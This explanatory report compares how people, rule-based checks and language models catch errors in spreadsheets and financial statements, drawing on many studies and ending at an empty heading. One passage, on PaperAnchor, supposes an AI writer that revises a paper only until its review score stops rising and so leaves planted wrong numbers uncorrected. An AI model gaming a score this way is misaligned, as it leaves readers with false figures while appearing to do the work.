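The drop from 81% to 46% matters because a large spreadsheet rarely contains just one error. Even 72 errors are less than 0.1% of 91,000 formula cells, well below the usual estimates of 1% to 5%. Many of those cells are probably copies of the same formula, though. It isn't clear why detection fell, but Claude may have stopped after listing a reasonable number of problems, as Panko's students did.

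Claude found nearly all the errors in calculation logic, syntax and hard-coding, and did worst on transcription and units. It found 14 of the errors in only one round or not at all, and all 14 were in cells with a valid formula and a believable result. Some were values that a reviewer could check only against a source, like the swapped digits in the regional sales sheet. Others were wrong labels or units with nothing nearby to show they were wrong, errors in cells with no similar cells for comparison, and references to the wrong cell that still gave a plausible result.

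These results come from a health-economic workbook and may not carry over to finance, because the linked statements in a financial model give a reviewer more to compare.

### Comparing the misses

The most detailed human results come from Anderson's experiment, which Aurigemma and Panko report. The categories in the two studies don't match exactly, so this comparison is approximate.

| Error | People who found it | Claude Opus 4.8 |
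|---|---|---|
| Wrong value typed into the data | 32% | Did worst on transcription and units |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | Missed some that gave believable results |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | Found nearly all errors in calculation logic |
| Number typed where a reference should be | 55% | Found nearly all hard-coding errors |
| Number stored as text | 15% | Found nearly all syntactic and structural errors |

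People and Claude both have trouble catching wrong inputs and some wrong references. For example, the formula that based West's commission on South's sales has the right form and gives a believable result.

People and models probably also both have trouble with omissions, though there is less evidence for models. Panko cites an experiment by Brown and Gould in which 44% of spreadsheets were wrong when omissions weren't counted as errors and 63% when they were. He adds that people rarely detect omissions, especially when the builder has misunderstood the situation. None of the seven categories Ribes and colleagues used is specifically for missing items. A language model may flag a budget that has no line for tax, because most budgets have one, but it can't detect that a company's East region is missing unless something in the file mentions that region.

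The clearest difference is in calculation logic, where Claude did very well and people do badly. Part of the gap may come from how researchers plant errors. Someone who changes one working formula usually leaves similar formulas nearby that still use the right method, but a builder who misunderstands the method may repeat the mistake throughout the spreadsheet. In the student spreadsheets that Aurigemma and Panko used, 81 of the 97 natural errors were mistakes in the builder's plan, a kind of error that inspectors found harder to spot.

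A number stored as text is hard for people to spot because it looks almost the same on screen as any other number, but a model that reads the file's contents can detect the data type. Galletta and colleagues compared paper with screens and found that layout matters to people in other ways too.

Length and fatigue also affect people and models differently. Aurigemma and Panko write that software inspectors' detection rate falls rapidly when they cover more than 100 to 200 lines an hour. At 200 an hour, reading 91,000 formulas would take 455 hours, though skipping exact copies would greatly reduce this. A model doesn't get tired, but it still does worse on long documents. Claude also gave different verdicts on 13 of the 72 errors from one round to the next.

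People's misses also vary more from one reader to the next. In Anderson's experiment, 42% of the users missed even the easiest error, which the others caught. Claude came closer to either always catching a given error or always missing it, which suggests that the same model will often miss the same errors on another reading.

### Why small models accept 5 + 8 = 16

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, looked inside four small language models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) to find out how they check arithmetic. Each model had to judge short solutions to problems such as how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and gets 8 more.

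Each solution showed a sum and then repeated the result in a final statement. In some, the error was in only one of these places, for example "5 + 8 = 16" followed by a statement that Jane has 13 apples. In others, both places gave 16. The researchers paired each wrong solution with a correct one, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly.

Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a model trained for mathematics, judged 99% of pairs correctly when the wrong number was only in the sum, but 3% when the same wrong number was also in the final answer. The general version, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fell from 61% to 12%. Both of the lower scores are below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each solution, so the models weren't guessing. They tended to accept a wrong answer because it matched the sum.

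Yet all four models produced 13 every time they were given "5 + 8 =". They had the ability to find the error but didn't use it when they judged the solution.

To explain this, the researchers traced which parts of each model affected its verdict. A language model processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers compared a model's activity on wrong and correct solutions and estimated how much each connection changed the verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on this task.

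Bertolazzi and colleagues call some of the most important parts *consistency heads*. These heads, in the lower and middle layers, respond to whether the digits in the sum match those in the final statement. When one number is 16 and the other is 13, a typical head strongly links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. When both numbers are 16 or both are 13, it strongly links both pairs of digits.

The researchers then tested whether these heads affect the verdict. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on a solution with 16 in both places, but replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on a solution where only the sum was wrong. This made the model much better at rejecting the error.

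The correct sum appears in the model's activity too late to help. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the sum from each layer, and for Qwen it succeeded only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had already compared the digits. When the researchers added activity from layer 22, where the sum was available, to layer 1, the model's accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Its accuracy on errors in the sum alone didn't fall much.

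Phi-3-Mini also fits this explanation. It was the only one of the four models whose middle layers already held much information about the correct sum, and it did best on consistent errors, with 41%. But four models are too few to establish a pattern.

These models were small, the sums used single digits, and the models gave a verdict without first reasoning step by step. A model that writes out "5 + 8 = 13" before deciding can compare the 16 with its own answer. This may be one reason Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model, found nearly all the planted errors in calculation logic.

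The experiment doesn't explain most of Claude's misses. A reviewer can reject 5 + 8 = 16 by adding the numbers, but can't discover by addition that North's 421 should be 412.

### Why people accept a believable answer

People can also calculate the right answer and still fail to use it. Panko draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In Kahneman's best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball actually costs five cents.

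Most people who get this wrong could check their answer in a few seconds, but it feels right, so they see no reason to. Panko adds that people often unknowingly answer an easier question than the one they were asked. A spreadsheet reviewer may ask whether 1,009 looks about right for total sales, and treat a yes as proof that the figure is correct.

Experiments on simple arithmetic show that the size of an error affects how easily people catch it. In *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties*, participants had to reject numbers that were not the product of a multiplication. They took 583 milliseconds to reject numbers far from the correct product, with 97% accuracy, but took 606 milliseconds and made more mistakes when the wrong number was close.

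*Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems* compared small, medium and large gaps between a proposed answer and the correct one. People responded 196 milliseconds faster to medium gaps than to small ones, but only 36 milliseconds faster to large gaps than to medium ones. Accuracy improved significantly only between small and medium gaps. People seem to reject a wrong answer easily once the gap is moderate, and a larger gap helps little.

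Large errors are easier to catch partly because people can take a shortcut. *Implicit Learning of Arithmetic Regularities Is Facilitated by Proximal Contrast* gives the example of 225 ÷ 15 = 345. Dividing by 15 can't make 225 larger, so a reader can reject the equation without working it out. The equation 225 ÷ 15 = 13 is also wrong, but a reader has to do the division to be sure.

These tasks took people about a second or less and used sums they could do in their heads. The results show which errors are harder to spot, but not how many a reviewer of company accounts would miss.

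In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave college students an onscreen calculator that secretly changed some answers. In one study it added 15%, so a calculation that should give 1,000 would show 1,150. A student counted as suspicious if they reported a problem, overrode the answer or redid the calculation. The paper describes the results as a demonstration of "uncritical calculator usage". Readers may trust a spreadsheet in the same way, because they know that Excel adds correctly and can forget to ask what it is adding.

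Expectations can also influence which checks people choose. Panko warns that people testing a spreadsheet tend to pick inputs that are likely to show it works. Someone who tries a 5% commission on sales of 100 and gets 5 will feel reassured, but hasn't tested whether each row uses the right region's sales.

Panko reports that people proofreading text catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live". Numbers have no equivalent of a non-word, because almost any string of digits is a valid number. A reader has to know something about North's sales to suspect that 421 is wrong.

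### When the data can't reveal the error

People and small models may skip a calculation for different reasons, but even a perfect reasoner would miss some errors if it had only the spreadsheet. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (Klein and Hoffart, 2026) uses Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show how this happens with databases.

Suppose half of all the sheets a checker sees are correct and half contain an error. Let P(F) be the share of correct sheets that it flags, and Q(F) the share of wrong ones. It makes a mistake when it flags a correct sheet or passes a wrong one, so its error rate is

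½P(F) + ½(1 − Q(F)) = ½ − ½(Q(F) − P(F)).

The difference Q(F) − P(F) is at most τ, the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any pattern in what the checker sees. The error rate is therefore at least ½ − τ/2. Even the best possible checker is wrong 35% of the time when τ is 0.3, and does no better than guessing when τ is zero.

In the regional sheet, North could plausibly have sold either 412 or 421. A sheet with 421 entered by mistake looks the same as a correct sheet from a year when North sold 421, so τ is close to zero for this kind of error. Last year's figure of 398 is little help, because either number would be a believable rise. If someone typed 4,120, τ would be close to one. The limit on detecting plausible errors applies equally to an accountant, a language model and any future system, unless they have other information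 such as a sales record.

Klein and Hoffart tested the idea on pairs of artificial databases of customers, orders and items. One database in each pair followed all the rules and the other broke one, but their distributions of values were almost identical. For example, the researchers added small amounts to some order totals and subtracted the same amount from others. The changes were about 0.1% of the average total, so the column looked the same overall, but the altered totals no longer matched the prices, discounts and taxes behind them.

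With τ below 0.02, a checker that sees only these distributions must be wrong at least 49% of the time. Three machine-learning systems scored between 50.0% and 50.2% accuracy, and increasing the training data from 50 to 5,000 pairs didn't help. Other checkers had more information to work with:

| What the checker had | Orders for nonexistent customers | Items moved between orders | Altered order totals | Forbidden changes of order status |
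|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of values only | 54% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Links between tables and pairs of values | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Results of seven checks based on the rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are detection rates, so the roughly 50% in the top row is no better than guessing. One of the seven checks recalculates each order total using the formula that should have produced it, so it easily finds the altered totals.

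Klein and Hoffart conclude that no model can beat guessing on such data without executable rules, even if it has access to every row. This goes further than their proof, which applies only to summaries of the data. Someone with the rows could compare a total with the prices beside it, and might work out the tax formula from enough correct orders. One system did no better than chance with the raw rows, but this shows only that it failed to find the rule. In the middle row of the table, a system caught three of the four kinds of violation without being given the rules.

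GPT-5.5 also received the database's rules and the code that enforced them. When set to reason harder, it rejected all 50 rule-breaking databases, but it also rejected all 50 correct ones. When it could run its own database queries, it still rejected every correct database, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 17 cases of altered totals. Its queries often looked at the right tables but tested the wrong condition, or left out the check on totals. The test was small and used artificial data, but it shows that a reviewer who has the rules can still turn them into the wrong checks.

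### Correct formulas with wrong values

Someone who reads formulas can also approve a calculation that gives the wrong number. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) shows how often this can happen in spreadsheets built by AI models. In each task, a model must build a financial workbook that would take a human expert at least five hours. When the model has to start from an empty file, another AI model gives separate scores for the accuracy of the values, the choice of formula inputs, and adherence to banking conventions for presentation.

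| Model | Values | Formulas | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 89% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 87% | 74% |

A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of them contains a wrong number. The formula "North's sales times 5%" is correct whether North's cell holds 412 or 421. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that reviewed the health-economic workbook, got 87% of the formula checks right but only 61% of the values.

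This doesn't mean that 39% of its inputs were wrong, because one bad input near the start of a calculation can spoil every value that depends on it. Vals AI reports that models tend to do worst on valuations based on projected cash flows and on leveraged buyouts, both of which involve long chains of linked calculations. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on each, compared with 87% on summaries of company data, where an error is more likely to affect only a few cells.

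The benchmark tests how well models build workbooks, not how well they review them. It also checks different items for values and formulas, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between them shows why a neat layout and sensible formulas can be poor evidence, for a person or another model, that a workbook's numbers are correct.

### The five missing countries

The spreadsheet behind a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff contained a range error and a wrong value, and neither was obvious from the published results. Reinhart and Rogoff reported that advanced economies grew much more slowly when public debt was above 90% of GDP. They calculated average growth of −0.1% for these countries between 1946 and 2009, compared with 2.8% for countries with debt between 60% and 90%. Politicians used the research to argue for cutting public debt.

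Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, couldn't reproduce the results from the data on the economists' website. They asked for the original spreadsheet and found that its formulas averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This is the same kind of mistake as the short sum in the regional sheet, but omitting a few rows usually makes a total noticeably smaller, which isn't true of an average.

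Only Belgium made a difference to the result for high debt. Austria and Denmark had no years above 90%, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already left out the relevant years for Australia and Canada. They took one average for each country and then averaged those, which gave seven countries:

| Country | Average growth in years with high debt |
|---|---|
| Greece | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 2.4% |
| Italy | 1.0% |
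| Japan | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2.4% |
| United States | −2.0% |

The seven figures add up to −0.5, so their average is −0.07%, or −0.1% after rounding. Someone copied New Zealand's figure wrongly from another sheet, and it should have been −7.6%. Correcting that and adding Belgium's 2.6% makes the average 2.4 ÷ 8, or 0.3%.

Herndon and colleagues calculated a much higher average of 2.2%. Most of the difference came from decisions about which years to include and how to weight countries. New Zealand's single included year, for example, counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19. CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique* reports that Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but disputed the other criticisms.

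Readers of the published paper couldn't see the formula's range, but one of its growth numbers conflicted with an earlier version. For countries with debt between 60% and 90%, a bar chart showed growth of about 3.4%, while an appendix to the earlier version gave 2.8%. A careful reader or a language model could have noticed this and asked for the spreadsheet, although the conflict alone wouldn't have revealed the missing countries.

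A reviewer with the spreadsheet open could have counted 15 countries in the formulas' range and 20 in the data. In Anderson's experiment, 52% of people noticed a formula with an incomplete range. Comparing each formula with its neighbours would have helped less, because the averages and medians all left out the same five countries and so were consistent with each other, like the two 16s in the problem about Jane's apples.

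The copying error in New Zealand's figure would have been harder to find. A fall of 7.9% is as believable as a fall of 7.6%, so a person or a model would have had to check the figure against the country's own sheet. The error changed the average by only 0.04 percentage points, but without it the published average of −0.1% would have rounded to zero.

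## Whether more reviewers find more errors

An extra reviewer helps only by catching errors the others missed. This applies whether the extra reviewer is another person, a second run of the same model, or a different model.

If reviewers missed errors independently, a few of them would find nearly all the errors. Together, k reviewers who each find a share p of the errors would find 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Three people who each find 63% would find 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%, but Panko's groups of three found only 83%. Three rounds of a model that finds about 80% each time would find about 99%, but in the health-economic workbook that Ribes and colleagues used, three rounds of Claude Opus 4.8 together found 64 of 72 errors, or 89%.

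### Easy errors and hard errors

The formula assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 95% chance of finding each error in one half of the list and a 31% chance in the other half. The average is still 63%. Three reviewers would find nearly all the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones (1 − 0.69³), or about 84% of all the errors.

| Reviewers | Found if all errors are equally hard | Found if half are easy and half are hard |
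|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 99% |

More generally, if each reviewer has a chance pᵢ of finding error i, the expected share of errors that k reviewers find is 1 minus the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For two or more reviewers, this is lower than the simple formula gives unless every pᵢ is the same.

The example fits Panko's result but doesn't prove that uneven difficulty caused it, since many other mixtures would fit too. It also matches Panko's finding that groups helped most with the errors that were hardest to detect, as having three reviewers adds 36 percentage points for hard errors but only 5 for easy ones. Differences in skill between students wouldn't explain the shortfall by themselves, because if students join groups at random, the average chance that all three miss an error is still the cube of the average chance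 that one student misses it.

Claude's misses were even less independent. It missed eight errors in all three rounds. If its misses had been independent, that number would have averaged less than one. A fourth round could add only those eight, and Claude would probably miss most of them again.

Repeating the review helped more when all 72 errors were in one workbook. Claude found eighteen of them in exactly one of the three rounds, compared with six when each error had its own workbook. Claude may have been able to recognise many of these errors but left them off some of its lists, in which case running it again is an easy way to find more.

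Extra reviewers can't help with an error like the swapped digits in the regional sales sheet if none of them has the sales record.

### Pairs who work separately

*A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) reports an experiment with 59 professionals in which pairs who tested a program separately and then pooled their findings did best on both errors found and cost.

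This makes sense if some errors are much harder to find than others. In the table's last column, the second reviewer adds 13 points and the third adds only 8 for the same effort. Panko's groups also found nothing new once they met, so most of the benefit of a second reviewer seems to come from each person reviewing alone.

Myers also found that the method people used affected how well they detected certain types of error. Group walkthroughs and inspections were as effective overall as computer-based methods. A second reviewer may therefore add more by using a different method from the first, for instance by tracing inputs to invoices while the first reads formulas.

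### How often language models make the same mistake

A second model costs less than a second accountant, but recent measurements suggest that models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies.

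Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

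If the correlation between models' errors stays at 0.391, adding more models cannot raise the effective number of independent models above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Kohli also found that item difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. The example of easy and hard errors can therefore explain only part of that shortfall. Models seem to find some items hard that people don't, so a person may add more to a panel of models than another model would. The comparable effective number for human judges was 5.8, though the answer key was the majority view of human judges, which may favour people.

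There is a similar difference in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

None of these tasks involved looking for wrong figures. The closest evidence comes from Thorne, who had 20 models check the same profit-and-loss sheet. The advanced models were generally good at detecting wrong formula references, but many models missed obvious numerical anomalies, and several overlooked formulas that left out fixed costs. Adding another model with the same weakness would leave many of the same errors undetected.

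### Pooling findings instead of voting

Companies that use several models often take a majority vote, which can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

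Someone checking figures can use a calculator to confirm that a total is wrong even if only one model flagged it and 14 others missed it, so the models don't need to agree. In the workbook with 72 errors, counting every error Claude flagged in any of its three rounds, rather than only those it flagged in a majority of rounds, raised the detection rate from 46% to 71%. The drawback of pooling flags this way is that the reviewer also has to check every model's false alarms.

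Pooling models can't find errors that every model misses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%, so a company that knows how alike each pair is can still underestimate how often they all fail. The nearest equivalent for document review is Lovering and colleagues' finding of 78 documents on which every model failed.

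### Is a different model better than a more accurate one?

For two reviewers, the trade-off between accuracy and independence follows from a short formula. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is what independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra overlap in what they miss. In the example with easy and hard errors, ρ is 0.44, even though the reviewers never talk to each other.

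Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) used this formula to study pairs of models from a set of 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, including claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

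Suppose two models each miss 30% of errors, with a correlation of 0.36. Together they miss 16.6%. Switching to a pair with a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to 14.5%, while replacing one of the original models with one that misses only 20% lowers it to 12.6%. At these rates, a more accurate second model helps more than one from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues found that individual pairs varied from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would benefit from testing the pair it plans to use.

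### Models that check models

A model that checks another model's figures tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to mark the others. Each marker inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family.

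A model reviewing its own work may also treat an error differently because it wrote it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle an error in their own output with how they handle the same error in someone else's text. Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4%, where zero would mean it corrected both equally well. Adding the word "Wait" after the error made models more likely to correct it, so they could correct such errors but often didn't.

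Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh start helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them in one of four ways:

| Review | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the session that produced the work | 28% | 26% |
| A second time in that session, with the first review visible | 23% | 21% |
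| In a new session, with only the finished work | 27% | 32% |
| In a new session, with the original instructions as well | 22% | 27% |

In Song's experiment, a second review by the model in the same session didn't help, and it did clearly worse than a review in a new session. But the new-session review wasn't significantly better than a single self-review once Song averaged several runs and excluded one with unverifiable records. Because Song planted the errors, the results don't show how well the model would catch its own mistakes. A model that misread a table while writing could misread it the same way in a new session.

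Finding an error also isn't enough if nobody acts on it. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 research papers and had Claude models review the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted a planted number, but the papers' scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. An AI writer that revises a paper until its score stops rising would have little reason to correct such errors.

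### People and models together

No published study seems to measure how many numerical errors a person and a language model find together in the same spreadsheet, compared with each working alone. Several studies come close.

In *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?*, Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues planted 40 errors in two large health-economic workbooks. Two senior economists, who worked separately and then reconciled their findings, found 22 within a five-hour limit. A general-purpose model that couldn't run calculations found 18, and 31% of its flags were correct. An AI agent that the researchers built for the job found 38, and 85% of its flags were correct.

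The researchers conclude that the agent and a senior expert worked best together, but give no detection rate for the pair. The agent missed only two errors, so an expert could have added at most two and would mainly have helped by dismissing false alarms. The economists could have added many more to the general-purpose model's findings. Together, they and the model would have found about 30 errors if their misses were independent, but the number could be anywhere from 22 to 40, depending on how much their findings overlapped.

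*A Structured AI Code Review Framework for Validating R-Based Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2026) plans to count this overlap, but in program code rather than spreadsheets. Its human results are still pending. Other work on combined review relies on assumptions about people. The reviewers in *Why Are HTA Reviewers Still Hunting for Coding Errors?* (2026) were simulated. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect.

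Studies of real people reading documents are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt-collection filings against a list of requirements. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took over 25% less time. They also made 62% fewer errors in judging the charge-off balance, the amount outstanding when the lender wrote off the debt.

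The gain was smaller when a model did the first pass and a person checked it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with human-only extraction for six reviews of medical research. Of 9,341 data items, 9.0% were wrong with the model's help and 11.0% without it. The rates of major errors were nearly the same, at 2.5% and 2.7%, but using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The researchers used versions of Claude that are now old.

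Some direct evidence also suggests that people and models make different mistakes. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model was right and the human reviewer wrong on 14 fields in one review (3.25%) and four in another (1.16%). Comparing the two extractions would have exposed those errors, much as double entry does.

### Checking less after a model has checked

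People may check a spreadsheet less carefully if they know that a model has already approved it. *When AI Gets HEOR Wrong* (2026) lists this complacency as one way that AI-assisted health economics can fail, but doesn't measure it. No study seems to have tested for it in spreadsheet reviewers.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested something similar with a model as the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked 40 short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and 12 of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The instructions told Claude to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. When Claude had the correct error rate, 30% of drafts, it missed none of the errors. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts had errors, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and missed 9 of the 12.

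Claude corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only because it checked less. Telling it to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified barely helped. At the stated costs, checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had errors, so skipping the check was a reasonable response to false information. A company could cause the same problem by telling its second reviewer that the first is more reliable than it is.

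*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the closest experiment on people. In it, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a wrong score of 5 out of 10. They could see which of the five answers were right, so they only had to count the right ones. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' own scores were off by an average of 1.4 points if the wrong score supposedly came from a colleague, and the gap was 22% larger if it supposedly came from an AI system. When the work deserved 2, the supposed source made no significant difference.

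This result suggests that people sometimes accept a model's number even when they have everything they need to correct it. However, these teachers saw a score that a model had supposedly produced, rather than a spreadsheet that a model had approved.

People can also give a model's findings too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists did no better on average when they had AI predictions. The radiologists relied too little on the predictions and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. Auditors may have a similar problem with automated tests. According to NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, they are less likely to follow up on warning signs from data-analysis tests they didn't help develop.

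## Whether mechanical checks beat judgement on the same errors

Statcheck recalculated p-values, Panko's students read a spreadsheet, and the models in FIND searched long reports, so their scores don't show which method is better. A fair comparison needs mechanical checks and judgement applied to the same figures. Few studies have done this, and their results are mixed. A short list of exact rules did better than 13 of 14 language models on company accounts, but people checking student spreadsheets found more than ten times as many errors as auditing programs did.

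### Rules and language models on the same accounts

Panda built FinVerBench from the annual reports of 43 large US companies. Each case contains a shortened balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement. Panda planted 1,942 errors of four types, one per case. Most were one of six sizes, from 0.5% to 20%. A rule-based checker tested 15 accounting equations, such as assets = liabilities + equity.

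| Type of error | What the change does | Share the 15 rules found |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Items no longer add up to a subtotal or total | 31% |
| Cross-statement | Two statements disagree, for example on net income | 100% |
| Year-over-year | A prior-year figure or a yearly change no longer matches | 14% |
| Magnitude | Any one visible figure is off by a set percentage | 32% |
| All | | 53% |

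The rules allowed a gap of only 0.01%, so the size of an error hardly mattered. They caught a 0.5% change if it broke one of the 15 equations and missed a 20% change if it broke none. Raising the tolerance to 1% cut the share of errors they found to 39%.

The rules raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered sets of accounts. This was guaranteed, because Panda chose equations that held exactly in the unaltered data and calculated some missing figures to make the equations hold. The same rules might raise some false alarms on raw filings.

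Adding more rules didn't help. With 30 rules, the checker found every error but also flagged every clean statement. One problem was that some equations left out line items. For example, capital expenditure is only part of the cash a company spends on investing, so treating the two as equal can produce a gap of more than 1,000% in correct accounts.

Panda then gave 105 cases, 62 with an error and 43 without, to 14 language models:

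| Checker | Errors found | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Subtracting the last column from the one before it roughly measures how well a checker tells wrong accounts from right ones. The rules score 52 points, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 100, and no other model scores above 29.

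Newer models weren't necessarily better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged every clean statement, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of them. All 14 models are now behind the leading ones, and each checked every case only once.

### Correct sums over missing lines

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to a real gap between the figures shown, so most of the false alarms didn't come from bad arithmetic. For Cisco, for example, the model correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with the reported $35.0 billion in total current assets. The other $16.8 billion consisted of items such as prepaid expenses, which the shortened balance sheet left out.

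The prompt made this mistake more likely. Its checklist included checking whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets. Neither equation holds for a typical large company. A model that followed the checklist literally was doing much the same as the 30-rule program, so some of the apparently poor judgement came from applying bad rules mechanically.

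Panda wrote another prompt warning that a subtotal may include lines that aren't shown, but reports no results for it. The checklist can't fully explain the false alarms, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement when given only a general instruction to look for errors. For the other 13 models, nobody knows how much the prompt mattered.

Complete information seems to help. In their test, Wang and colleagues supplied the transactions behind each line, and even GPT-3.5 didn't flag correct statements as wrong.

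The models also had little chance to look anything up, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were instructed not to run commands, open files or browse. Panda argues that a calculator wouldn't have prevented the false alarms, since the sums were already right. That is convincing, but a model that could open Cisco's full filing might have found the missing $16.8 billion. The results therefore compare rules with models reading a shortened page, which is rarely how an auditor would work.

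### Rounding the planted errors

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended partly on stray decimals in some of the altered figures, which the model sometimes gave as its reason for flagging them. At other times it did a real check, such as noticing that net income was 103,868.64 on one statement and 101,832 on another.

Decimals may have been almost the only clue to some of the errors. Changing the inventory figure in Cisco's shortened balance sheet, for example, doesn't break any equation, because the items shown didn't add up to the total before the change either.

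Panda therefore rounded the planted figures to the precision of each statement and tested Claude Sonnet 4 again. The model found 49 of the 62 errors (79%) and still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B fell from 94% to 84%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66%. The other models have no complete results on rounded figures, so their scores in the table may also be too high.

Even at 79%, Claude Sonnet 4 found many more errors than the rules. Rounding should hardly affect the rules, which compare values regardless of how they are written. Panda's paper doesn't break down the 13 missed errors by type. If any were cross-statement errors, running the rules as well would have caught them.

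### How many flags would be real

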